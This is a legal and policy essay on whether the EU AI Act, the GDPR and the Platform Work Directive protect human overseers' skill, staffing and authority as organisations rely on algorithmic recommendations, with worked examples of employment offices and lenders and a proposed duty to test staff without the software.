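### Whose rights are at risk

Article 1 of the Act, as reproduced in AGORA, an online archive of AI laws, includes democracy, the rule of law and environmental protection among fundamental rights. None of these belongs to one person, so a supporter of the argument could say that the Act also protects a public office's capacity to judge. The Polish profiling software departed from the law it was supposed to apply, and an office where nobody can notice such a departure depends on its software for the rule of law.

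This reading relies heavily on Article 1, which describes the Act's purpose and imposes no obligations by itself. Article 14(2) mentions only health, safety and fundamental rights. Lawmakers used wider wording elsewhere: Article 82 covers "other aspects of public interest protection", and the definition of a widespread infringement covers harm to people's "collective interests". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives the functioning of democratic institutions as an example of such an interest. If Article 14 already covered interests of this kind, lawmakers would hardly have needed the wider wording.

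The premise holds in a narrower form. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and a loss of skill can make harm to individuals more probable. Suppose an employment office's software wrongly denies help to 100 people a year, and counsellors correct 60 of these mistakes. After some years with little practice, they correct only 20. The number of people who wrongly go without help rises from 40 to 80, although the software has not changed. Levitina counts good administration among the rights that automated decisions threaten, because people may lose fair, justified and contestable public decisions. A provider that relies on counsellors to keep the risk acceptable should therefore consider how long they will remain able to catch the software's mistakes.

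But suppose an update then cuts the software's mistakes to ten a year, and the counsellors notice two of them. Eight people wrongly go without help, far fewer than before, and the counsellors can barely assess anyone by themselves. The risk has fallen by the Act's measure. The Act protects the counsellors' judgment as a safeguard for other people, so a provider can argue that good software needs less of that safeguard.

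### Ordinary use and foreseeable risks

Article 9 requires the provider to analyse known and reasonably foreseeable risks in intended use and in foreseeable misuse. This wording makes the second premise easy to accept, because the credit officer who correctly agreed with the software 40 times in a day was using it as the provider intended.

A provider might rightly reply that nobody has shown that credit officers lose their skill, but a risk can be foreseeable before anyone has measured it. Laux and Ruschemeier quote an opinion in which the European Parliament warned that over-trust in AI makes people miss opportunities to gain experience and refine their skills. The preamble to the final Act does not repeat the warning. A court could infer from the omission that lawmakers did not want to regulate the problem. The better view is probably that Article 9 covers all foreseeable risks to fundamental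 rights, so lawmakers had no need to list this one.

### What the provider can change

The European Commission's *Article 9* limits the provider's risk management to risks that the provider can reasonably reduce or eliminate through the system's development or design, or through adequate technical information. Some loss of skill is such a risk, because design can reduce it. The credit officers in the earlier example each decided about 4,800 applications a year. If the software withheld its score in 5% of files until the officer had decided, each officer would still make 240 unaided decisions a year, or roughly one every working day.

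Article 9(5) gives a feature that withholds the score priority over a warning in the manual. The provider must first use design to reduce the risks it has identified, as far as technically feasible, and then add controls for what remains. It must also give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Withholding a score is technically simple, so a provider that had listed loss of skill as a risk would find it hard to justify relying only on a warning.

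The provider can avoid this by judging the remaining risk acceptable. The Act requires that judgment but does not define how much risk is acceptable, and for most stand-alone systems the provider checks its own work. In *The European Union's AI Settlement*, the Maltese lawyer Gauci writes that accepting residual risk is the language of product safety rather than of a bill of rights. Following the scholars Yiyang Mei and Matthew Sag, Gauci argues that the Act uses the language of rights but in substance manages risk.

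A loss of staff mostly fails the test in Article 9(3). If the lender lets 41 of its 42 officers go, the provider cannot replace them by changing a screen. It can warn the lender, but it does not control hiring.

The instructions for use could partly close the gap. If the provider's instructions say that everyone who oversees the system should decide at least 200 files a year without a score, the lender must follow them. Its freedom under Article 26(3) to organise its own resources only lets it choose how to carry out the oversight measures, so it could not drop the 200 files. But it could comply by appointing only one overseer, and a provider that demands unaided work will lose customers to a competitor that does not.

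Article 9(5) also supports the argument by requiring the provider, when reducing risks, to consider the experience, education and training it can expect of the deployer, and the context in which it presumes people will use the system. Article 9(2) makes risk management a continuous process throughout the system's life. A provider that designed its software in 2027 for officers with 15 years' experience should therefore check, by 2037, whether lenders still employ such officers. If they do not, the original risk assessment no longer holds. Of the provider's duties, these come closest to covering a gradual loss of judgment, although a provider could still say that it had no way of knowing how experienced the lenders' officers were.

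### Laux and Ruschemeier on automation bias

Automation bias is the only weakness of human overseers that the Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier believe that Article 14 is the first rule in EU law to mention a cognitive bias. Besides workload and screen design, researchers have linked the bias to tiredness, training, accountability for results, task complexity and the social environment. The deployer controls most of these, but Article 14 obliges only the provider to enable overseers to be aware of the bias.

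Laux and Ruschemeier suggest closing this gap by reading Articles 14 and 26 together. An overseer who does not know about automation bias arguably lacks the "necessary competence" that Article 26 requires, so the deployer would also have to raise awareness of the bias to the extent that it controls the causes. They also argue that because Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, providers should take measures that make the bias less likely, and that a mere notice is not enough.

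One possible reply is that the Act's modest wording suits the state of the science. Laux and Ruschemeier accept that researchers still disagree about why people trust machines too much and how to prevent it, and that people can also trust them too little. Many professionals trusted the machine too little in the European Commission's hiring and lending experiment. A provider that taught such people to be suspicious could make their decisions less accurate, though suspicion of the biased system in the experiment might also have reduced discrimination. This is a good reason not to prescribe one remedy for every system, but it doesn't rule out testing, which can count mistaken overrides as well as mistaken agreement.

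A provider could also reply that it has to *enable* awareness and is not responsible for whether overseers are actually aware. Laux and Ruschemeier reject this because a provider that never checks whether its measures work cannot know whether oversight is effective. Their reading seems right about the interface, but the provider is harder to blame when an overseer ignores a clear warning at the end of a ten-hour shift.

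The third reply concerns proof, and here Laux and Ruschemeier largely agree with the sceptics. A single decision rarely shows bias, and repeating an oversight process as an experiment after a complaint would be slow and expensive. They expect courts to rely on experts, who could examine time stamps and the information overseers had received. But even an expert needs to know what the right decision was. In an example they take from other researchers, a provider treats a selection as unfair if one group's success rate is below 80% of the most successful group's. Ten men and ten women apply, and four men and three women get interviews. The women's rate is 75% of the men's, which is low enough to warn the overseer. But inviting one more woman would have made the rates equal, and an overseer who accepts the list may have judged the applicants fairly. Discrimination law also does not bind the overseer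 to the provider's 80% threshold.

Even on the strictest reading, the AI Act's oversight duties address over-reliance in individual cases, and a credit officer can lose skill without over-relying on the system in any of them. Some remedies help with both problems. An officer who has to record a view before seeing the score is less likely to copy the score and also gets practice, whereas a training video about bias gives no practice.

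### What monitoring could detect

The fourth premise depends on three articles that apply after a system goes on sale.

Article 72 of the AI Act requires the provider to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, so that it can tell whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. These include effective human oversight under Article 14, so the provider arguably has to check whether oversight stays effective, for instance by comparing how many errors overseers catch each year. A provider will prefer a narrower reading, under which the system still complies as long as a competent person *could* oversee it, even if competent people become harder to find.

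The provider also needs data from deployers, but Article 72 refers to data that they "may" provide. A lender must inform the provider about the system's operation where relevant, but it has little reason to volunteer that its staff are getting worse at their jobs.

The original Act empowered the Commission to adopt a binding, harmonised template for monitoring plans, which might have settled what providers must ask. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) removed that power so that providers would have more flexibility. The Commission must now publish guidance with a voluntary template instead. That template could still include a question about overseers' skill, but a provider could leave the question out.

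Incident reports are less promising. Under Article 73 of the AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a provider must report a serious incident once it has established a link, or a reasonable likelihood of one, between the incident and its system, and at the latest 15 days after it or the deployer becomes aware of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. These deadlines suit events that happen on a particular day, not the gradual decline of a credit officer's skill.

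The definition of a serious incident is a more basic obstacle, because it requires an incident or malfunctioning of the AI system itself. In its draft guidance, the European Commission describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance and gives misclassifications and significant drops in accuracy as examples. If the software works as intended while the staff who work with it lose their skill, there is no such deviation. The Commission also reads the part on fundamental rights narrowly, requiring reports only of infringements that significantly interfere with those rights on a large scale.

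Article 73 might still reveal a loss of judgment after it has done damage. Suppose that in year eight the lender's software begins to refuse everyone from certain neighbourhoods, which is one of the Commission's examples of a reportable infringement, and officers who would have noticed in year one do not. The provider must report the incident, investigate it and take corrective action. A thorough investigation would cover why nobody at the lender stopped the refusals, but a provider that examined only the software would fix the fault without addressing the officers' loss of judgment.

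The European Commission's *Article 82* has the widest wording. A market surveillance authority can act against a high-risk system that complies with the Act but still presents a risk to health, safety, fundamental rights or other aspects of public interest protection. It must then require the provider or another responsible operator, which can include the deployer, to take all appropriate measures to remove the risk. An authority could try to use this against an employment office whose counsellors can no longer assess anyone on their own, and order it to let them decide some cases without the software.

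The authority would face two difficulties. First, it can use Article 82 only after evaluating the system under Article 79, which covers risks to the health, safety or fundamental rights "of persons". The preamble passage on artificialintelligenceact.eu describes the safeguard procedure in similar terms and does not mention the wider public interest. The authority would therefore probably have to start from likely harm to jobseekers. Second, the required result is that "the AI system concerned" no longer presents the risk, which suits a defective product better than an office whose staff get too little practice. Gauci calls this procedure classic product safety logic. The Commission then reviews whether the national measure was justified, so an authority that tried a novel interpretation would have to defend it to the Commission.

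### Ten systems and one official

All these rules apply to one system at a time. Suppose a counsellor spends 1,000 hours a year assessing jobseekers without any software. Over several years, the employment office introduces ten systems, each from a different provider. One summarises work histories, for example, and another suggests training courses. Each system complies with the Act and replaces 80 of the counsellor's original 1,000 hours, or 8%.

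| Systems already in use | Unaided hours left | Share of those hours the next system takes over |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 8% |
| Five | 600 | 13% |
| Nine | 280 | 29% |
| Ten | 200 | |

Each of the ten providers can truthfully write that its system leaves 92% of the original work untouched, but together the systems leave only 20%. The tenth system takes over more than a quarter of the work that remained when it was introduced, though its provider may not know that the other nine exist.

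No assessment required by the Act covers the combined effect of the ten systems. Each provider's risk management concerns its own system. Article 72 requires an analysis of the interaction with other AI systems "where relevant", but the natural reading of "interaction" is that one system's output affects another's, as when a CV summary feeds a ranking. Systems that never exchange data could take over the counsellor's work without interacting in this sense. One could argue that the ten systems interact through the counsellor they all assist, but this reading is less natural.

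The employment office knows about all ten systems, but Article 27 requires it to assess only the high-risk ones, each before first use, and some of the ten may not be high-risk. If four of them perform only narrow procedural tasks without profiling anyone, and the office added up the lost practice from the other six, it would count 480 hours lost and conclude that 520 remained, when the true figure would be 200.

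An authority acting under Article 82 would have to decide which system presents the risk. Removing any one of them gives the counsellor back 80 hours, and each provider can argue with some justification that its product is not the problem.

The remaining 20% may be enough. If a full assessment takes half an hour, 200 hours allow for 400 a year, and a counsellor who does that many is probably still good at it. But if the 200 hours consist of a few minutes at the end of every case, the counsellor never does a full assessment. An office that wanted to preserve judgment would therefore have to consider which tasks remain as well as how many hours, which the Act allows but does not require.

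### Systems already on the market

Even these limited duties will not apply to many systems for years. Article 111(2), which the European Union reworded in 2026, exempts older systems unless they undergo "significant changes in their designs". The exemption covers all of "this Regulation" except the prohibitions in Article 5, so it extends to monitoring, incident reports and action against compliant but risky systems, as well as to Articles 14 and 26.

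Orrick paraphrases the condition as whether a system is "substantially modified". But the Act defines "substantial modification" separately, partly by what the provider foresaw in its original conformity assessment. An old system may never have had such an assessment, so "significant changes" probably needs its own meaning. Many lenders regularly retrain their scoring models on new repayment data. If retraining is a significant design change, they will lose the exemption soon after December 2027. If "design" means only the method and the type of data, a lender could retrain the same model for decades without the Act applying to it.

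The exemption also discourages providers from improving the oversight features of old systems. Adding a practice mode or rebuilding the override screen might count as a significant design change, which would bring the system under the whole Act.

If the bank that loses 10% of its 40 credit officers each year buys an exempt model in late 2027 and keeps it for ten years, 14 of the original officers will remain.

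The deadline of 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities still leaves a long gap. An employment office that introduced such a system in 2026 could use it for four years before the Act required it to assign competent overseers, and by then it might have no earlier results to compare its counsellors' skill against. The deadline may also not cover some public bodies, because it depends on whom a system is intended for. A provider that sells a recruitment tool to companies could argue that a ministry's purchase of the tool does not bring it under the deadline.

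### Standards, logs and wider assessments

Supporters of the Act can answer that it could help prevent loss of skill without mentioning it, largely through standards. Laux and Ruschemeier propose that standards refer to the current state of research, so that providers have to keep their knowledge of automation bias up to date. They suggest that the "gold standard" may be to test a given oversight arrangement on real people, but doubt that lawmakers and standards bodies would want to prescribe anything so costly for every system. The draft oversight standard has since included a heading on testing for automation bias, so they may have been a little too pessimistic.

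Article 9 supplies a framework for such tests. The provider must test a high-risk system before it goes on sale, against metrics and probabilistic thresholds defined in advance. A standard could also set a threshold for people, for example that overseers must catch 80% of planted errors. If they catch 84% in 2027, the system passes. Detecting a later loss of skill would require repeating the test, for example in 2032, with the people who then do the job. Article 9(2) supports repeating it because risk management continues throughout the system's life, but the explicit rule on when to test covers only the period before sale. Until a standard or a court requires later tests, a provider can treat the 2027 result as final.

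Logs could reveal a decline in judgment without any new test. Suppose an employment office learns from appeals and later checks that its software was wrong in 5% of cases in year one and 4% in year five. Counsellors overrode it in 4% of cases in year one and 1% in year five, so they could have corrected up to four-fifths of the errors in year one but at most a quarter in year five. Better software cannot explain a drop that large. If the office knew only the override rates, it might well attribute the whole drop to better software.

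The Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, so an organisation that deletes them as soon as the law allows will never see a five-year trend. It could keep monthly totals instead, which take almost no space and need not identify anyone. A lender rarely learns which refusals were mistakes, so it would still need to plant errors or have staff decide some cases without the system for comparison.

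The duties to carry out impact assessments can be read most broadly. Levitina argues that the GDPR and the AI Act both neglect the quality of human overseers. She recommends that data protection impact assessments examine reviewers' competence and performance as well as confirm that a reviewer exists, and that whether human control works be assessed continuously. The same approach would suit the fundamental rights impact assessment under Article 27 of the AI Act, which must already describe human oversight. An employment office could add a page, updated every year, on how many unaided assessments its counsellors make across all ten of its systems.

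An authority would have trouble insisting on that page, because Article 27 covers specific risks of harm to the people a system affects and applies only to some deployers. Gauci adds that the GDPR assessment can force a controller to consult an authority before going ahead if a high risk remains, while the AI Act's assessment mainly documents how the deployer has dealt with foreseeable harm. Under the AI Act, an office that recorded a serious decline in its counsellors' skill could notify the authority and start using the system the same day.

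### What the text requires, permits and leaves out

For a new high-risk system, the Act treats the four effects of working from recommendations very differently.

| Effect | Required | Permitted | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance in a single case | The provider enables awareness of automation bias; the deployer assigns competent people | Standards and tests that measure whether overseers resist the bias | A fixed rate of errors that overseers must catch |
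| Loss of skill | Overseers have the competence they need to oversee the system | Unaided practice, repeated tests and instructions that demand them | Skills that nobody needs in order to oversee the system |
| Loss of staff and institutional knowledge | The deployer has competent people to assign | Larger teams and training without the software | A minimum number of staff; hiring decisions as part of the provider's risk management |
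| Loss of authority | Overseers can disregard the output and have the authority to do so | Asking for reasons for agreement as well as for overrides | Detailed rules on appraisals, bonuses and blame |

Much depends on what "necessary competence" means in the second row. An overseer has to decide when to disregard a score, and cannot do that well without some idea of what the right decision would be. A deployer could argue for a narrower reading, under which an overseer needs to know only how the software works, what its scores mean and how to stop it. If authorities accept the broader reading, Article 26 requires at least some people who can judge a case themselves, for as long as the deployer uses the system. A lender would then be in breach once its last such officer retired, even if its software had never made a mistake.

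That would be a real limit on the loss of judgment, though a lender with 200,000 applications a year might meet it with a handful of people. It would also depend on somebody noticing the loss. No article of the Act sets a date for a deployer to retest its overseers or review the combined effect of all its systems on its decisions. By contrast, the Platform Work Directive, an EU law on work organised through apps, requires companies to evaluate their automated systems regularly.

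## Rules that make organisations re-examine their own automation

The European Union's Platform Work Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), combines an individual right to review with a system-level duty. It covers digital labour platforms, which are companies such as Uber and Deliveroo that use automated systems to organise paid work through an app or website. Part of the directive concerns whether the people who do this work are employees. Most of the protections in its chapter on algorithmic management, the use of software to assign, price or evaluate work, also apply to people who are genuinely self-employed.

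The chapter applies whether software takes a decision or only supports it. A platform might avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by giving an employee a real part in each decision, but it would still have to follow the chapter's rules.

### Evaluation at least every two years

Under Article 10, a platform must oversee how automated decisions affect the people who work through it. It must evaluate these effects at least every two years, with workers' representatives involved. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled against a Deliveroo system that cut riders' access to shifts if they had missed work, even because of illness or a strike (Simet and Bacciarelli, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026). A platform could find such a fault without a lawsuit by comparing the shifts available to riders who had been ill with those available to other riders.

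An evaluation could also reveal harm that builds up slowly. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) describes freelancers who stay on online marketplaces for months while invitations from clients dwindle. Suppose a ranking system offers a courier 3% less work each month than the month before. No single drop looks alarming, but after two years the courier gets 48% of the original amount. Wang asks whether workers and regulators will see such decisions clearly enough to challenge them. That will depend partly on what each platform chooses to compare, because the directive prescribes no method.

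The platform must have enough people with the competence, training and authority to do this work. That includes authority to override automated decisions, and the platform may not dismiss, discipline or otherwise penalise them for using that authority. If they find a high risk of discrimination, or decisions that infringed someone's rights, the platform must take the steps necessary to avoid such decisions in future, which can mean changing the system or abandoning it.

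Workers' representatives receive the results and may consult an expert. A platform with more than 250 workers in the country pays for the expert if the cost is reasonable. Representatives of self-employed people can receive only the results that concern personal data, and the directive does not guarantee them a part in the evaluation.

Article 10 also requires that a human make any decision to restrict, suspend or close an account, or any equally harmful decision. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas, in which nearly a third said an algorithm had deactivated them at least once. Nearly half of those were later cleared of wrongdoing. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 10 has no exception for contracts or consent. But the directive does not specify how long the person must spend on a case, so a platform could still try to comply by having an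 employee confirm suspensions at a glance.

### Explanation, review and correction

Article 11 gives workers a right to an explanation of any decision that an automated decision-making system took or supported, and to a contact person to discuss it with. For a suspension, a refusal to pay or a similarly serious decision, the platform must provide written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR sets no such deadline.

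If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must also correct it within two weeks of adopting it. If a platform suspends a driver on 1 March and the driver asks for a review on 12 March, the platform must reply by 26 March, but it should have corrected an unlawful suspension by 15 March. On a literal reading, a platform therefore cannot safely wait for complaints before checking its suspensions.

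If correction is impossible, the platform must offer compensation. In either case it must take steps to prevent similar decisions, so it may have to change the system for everyone after one driver's complaint. Data protection authorities enforce the data protection aspects of these rules and can impose fines up to the GDPR's higher limit.

### Four countries on time

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the Platform Work Directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline, according to a count by the news site EUobserver reported two days later in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét* (Haász, 2026). Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had implemented parts of the directive, and Malta and Cyprus already had laws on platform workers' employment status. The main Czech provisions should apply from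 1 January 2027, according to *Czech Republic progresses implementation of the Platform Work Directive* (Szabová, 2026).

Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not even published a draft. Bronowicka and Kocher report in *Employees without Employers* (2026) that Germany's upper house had called on the government to present one. Stawiska reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery* (2026) that unions also fear some countries plan to weaken existing labour laws. The directive expressly provides that it does not justify reducing protection.

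If a country is late in writing the directive into national law, the Commission can take it to the EU Court of Justice, which can impose a fine. Until Germany passes such a law, however, a driver there normally cannot enforce the directive against a private platform and has to rely on the GDPR.

### Which losses an evaluation would find

The directive deals best with loss of authority, one of the four effects of working from machine recommendations. If a platform disciplined an overseer for overriding too often, the overseer could rely on Article 10. But the protection covers people whose function is oversight and evaluation, and a platform might argue that an employee who only decides on suspensions has a different function. A platform could probably also lawfully require overseers to fill in a box explaining their overrides, as Polish employment counsellors had to, since asking for reasons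 is hardly a penalty.

The evaluation can reveal over-reliance on software in individual cases if that reliance harms workers, because it also covers decisions that software only supported. It is much less likely to reveal a loss of skill or staff. Article 10 requires enough competent people to oversee the systems, but the evaluation measures how decisions affect workers, and nobody has to check whether the platform's staff could still make those decisions themselves.

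Suppose a delivery platform handles ten million deliveries a year and suspends 400 couriers. Its staff must decide on the 400 suspensions, which gives them some practice at judging misconduct, but they need not assign any deliveries. If the software assigns work fairly for ten years, the platform can pass five evaluations even though the last person who could assign deliveries without the software left in year three.

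This may not matter much for food delivery. It would matter more in an employment office that uses software to decide who gets support, but the directive does not apply there.

### Green's demand for evidence before adoption

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2021) examined 41 policies and concluded that they rest on the untested assumption that people can oversee algorithms effectively. Green argues that the evidence suggests people cannot, so these policies create a false sense of security and help agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for faulty systems. Even so, human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American proposals for government AI, according to Spatola (2026) in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*.

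Green would put the burden of proof on the agency. Before adopting an algorithm, the agency would have to justify using one for that kind of decision at all. It would also have to show that the proposed human oversight works. If no evidence exists, it would have to run experiments with people and the algorithm. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could go ahead only with approval. Monitoring would continue after adoption.

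Under the AI Act, an employment office can appoint competent overseers and start using a system without showing that they improve its decisions. Green's test would prevent the use of some of these systems. Oversight by the recruiters who corrected 12 of a ranking tool's errors but added 15 of their own would not count as working, however often they overrode the tool. This is why Green considers overrides a poor measure of oversight.

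If the advance test includes staff who decide without the algorithm, it could also give the agency a record of how well they perform before it adopts the software. The Polish employment offices had no such record. The agency would still need a follow-up, because results from 2027 would be weak evidence of how staff perform in 2037.

### Laux's institutionalised distrust

Johann Laux, who with Hannah Ruschemeier analysed the AI Act's rule on automation bias, points out that human overseers may themselves be incompetent or have the wrong incentives. Democracies guard against bad officials with elections, courts and the separation of powers, and these precautions give citizens a reason to trust the system. Laux proposes designing AI oversight on the same principle, which he calls "institutionalised distrust".

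An institution would have to justify its oversight with evidence and disclose how well it performs, and the people affected could challenge it. Auditors would rotate so that they did not depend on one client. Several oversight bodies would check each other, and groups would make some decisions. Laux wants technical standards to make information about overseers' performance public.

Laux acknowledges that these principles can conflict. An auditor who moves on every few years is harder to capture but has less time to learn how a system works. Laux also doubts that the AI Act's two-person check on biometric matches improves judgment much, because two people are usually too few to benefit from pooling their views, and suggests adding a third.

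These rules are meant to make oversight competent and honest rather than to preserve an organisation's ability to work without software. But distrust of self-assessment seems just as appropriate when testing that ability. An office that tests its own staff, chooses the files and hires the same examiner every time can expect good results whether or not its staff have that ability.

### Proposals from 2026

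Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that prolonged use of AI weakens the mental abilities that oversight requires, and they propose organisational protocols to counteract this. This is a position paper, and the colonoscopy studies are too mixed to support such a general claim. Still, the risk of losing skills seems plausible enough to justify measuring it.

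*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that staff form their own view before they see the system's recommendation, and that they give reasons whether they agree or disagree with it. It also recommends that the organisation audit a sample of cases where staff agreed, to check for rubber-stamping. Only the first measure gives staff practice at deciding alone. An audit can show that a counsellor read the file, but not what the counsellor would have decided without help.

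The European Commission is preparing a Quality Jobs Act that may extend rules on algorithmic management to ordinary employers. *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* (Aloisi and De Stefano, 2026) reports that Roxana Mînzatu, the responsible executive vice-president, hoped the Commission would adopt it in early December 2026. Parliament and Council would then have to agree to it.

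Aloisi and De Stefano want the act to require risk assessments and independent human review, and to keep employers responsible for software they buy. These rules would protect people managed by software, who can include those meant to oversee software. If a bank's system scores credit officers on how often they depart from its recommendations, it is managing them, and a risk assessment should cover how the scoring affects their willingness to disagree.

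*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) argues that, for now, contracts, if anything, will determine whether a human could really take over from a system. An employment office could require its supplier to provide a mode that hides recommendations. But jobseekers take no part in the negotiation, so they cannot raise the issue of lost skill there if neither the office nor the supplier cares about it.

### Cost, paperwork and delay

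Any duty to preserve judgment will take staff time. Aloisi and De Stefano cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers improved job quality and preserved productivity gains. This is some evidence that involving workers' representatives need not be expensive, but it doesn't show that practising without software takes little time.

A second worry is that organisations will produce documents instead of building competence. Lawyers call it "ossification" when procedures accumulate until an agency can hardly act. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) expresses the hope that AI could let oversight depend less on procedure and more on substance, and it also proposes institutions that support ongoing audits of agency actions. A blind test of real files seems closer to substantive oversight than another impact assessment, because poor results would show regardless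 of how much documentation the organisation produced. An organisation could still coach its staff for the test.

The test also needs right answers, but experienced counsellors can disagree about who needs help. Laux points out that people agree more easily on a benchmark for injuries than on one for fairness. A test can therefore measure agreement with a careful panel, which is a useful standard even though the panel can be wrong.

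Delay is the most serious objection to Green's proposal. If new software would prevent 500 wrongful refusals of support a year, a year-long approval process would leave 500 people wrongly refused. A quickly approved trial in half of the cases would help 250 of them and supply the evidence Green asks for. The objection is much weaker against a duty aimed only at cumulative loss. Staff skills decline over years, so an office could spend a few weeks recording how well its staff decide and then start using the software.

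### What the duty would have to specify

The duty should fall on the organisation that uses the software, because it hires and trains the staff and sets their targets. The provider would supply a way to hide recommendations.

The organisation should assess a type of decision rather than a single system. For example, an assessment of "who gets intensive support" would cover the combined effect of all the systems a counsellor uses, which assessing each system separately would miss.

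The best candidate for a measure is unaided accuracy, the share of sampled files in which staff reach the right answer before they see any recommendation. An outside body should draw the files at random, since the organisation would have a reason to pick easy ones. Neither override rates nor harm to the people the decisions are about is an adequate measure.

The law would also need a threshold, preferably relative to how staff performed before the organisation introduced the software. If nobody recorded this, the first test could serve as the baseline, but that would accept any decline in performance that had already happened. A comparison with similar organisations that still decide without software would be better, as long as such organisations exist.

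Finally, a failed test must have a consequence. The Platform Work Directive's remedy of changing or discontinuing a system suits software that harms workers, but it works poorly when the software is good and the staff have lost their skill, because discontinuing the system would leave the job to people who cannot do it unaided.

### An employment office with 60 counsellors

In an invented example, 60 counsellors at an employment office decide each year whether 30,000 jobseekers get intensive or standard support. Before the office introduces software, an outside body draws 600 files at random, ten for each counsellor. Three experienced counsellors from other offices also decide each of these files, and their majority view counts as the right answer. The office's counsellors agree with it in 82% of the files.

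The law sets the floor at 77%, five points below 82%, and requires a test every two years. In later tests, counsellors record their view of each new case before they see the software's recommendation and make the final decision. Each year 10% of the original counsellors leave and the office replaces them.

| Test | Right without software | Right with software | Original counsellors left |
|---|---|---|---|
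| Before the software | 82% | | 60 |
| Year 2 | 81% | 88% | 49 |
| Year 4 | 78% | 89% | 39 |
| Year 6 | 74% | 90% | 32 |

Jobseekers get better decisions throughout, even though the office has fallen below the floor by year 6. The kind of evaluation that Article 10 of the directive requires would probably find nothing wrong, and fewer people would have a reason to ask for a review.

With 600 files in each test, chance alone could produce a difference of between four and five points, so the year 4 result proves little. The eight-point drop by year 6 is too large to dismiss as chance, but it could have been chance if the office had tested only 100 files each time.

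At 30 minutes a file, one test takes the counsellors 300 hours and the panel 900. That equals about 0.6% of the office's working time over two years.

The results can also show what has gone wrong. Without software, the 32 original counsellors decide 79% of files correctly in year 6, and the 28 newer ones 68%. The original group's three-point decline could be chance. Most of the office's problem is that the newer counsellors never learned to decide without software, as the people they replaced had.

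Switching off the software would be a poor remedy, because if accuracy fell from 90% to 74%, the office would make 4,800 more wrong decisions a year. A better order would require newer counsellors to each record their own view of 100 cases before seeing the software's recommendation, and then discuss their mistakes with an experienced colleague. Jobseekers would still benefit from the software, because counsellors would see its advice before making the final decision. If the next test also failed, the authority could require the same procedure for a fixed share of all cases.

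The same 600 files can help to detect a loss of authority. Suppose the software was wrong in 60 of them, and counsellors were right at first in 24 of those but changed their answer in 14. More practice will not help with those 14 files, because the counsellors already knew the answer. The authority should ask them why they changed it. Some may have trusted the software too much, and others may have wanted to avoid writing a justification.

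The panel depends on the skill that the law is meant to preserve. If other offices lose their experienced counsellors at the same rate, three people who learned to assess jobseekers without software will eventually be hard to find, and the office will need to train future panel members long before then.

No calculation can determine whether 77% is the right floor. If the software made almost no mistakes, the public might reasonably accept a lower floor, or none for routine cases. It might want a higher floor for decisions that depend on fairness, such as how much weight to give to years spent caring for a relative. Green's public approval stage would be a sensible place to set the floor, while the office still employs people who can explain what it would be giving up.
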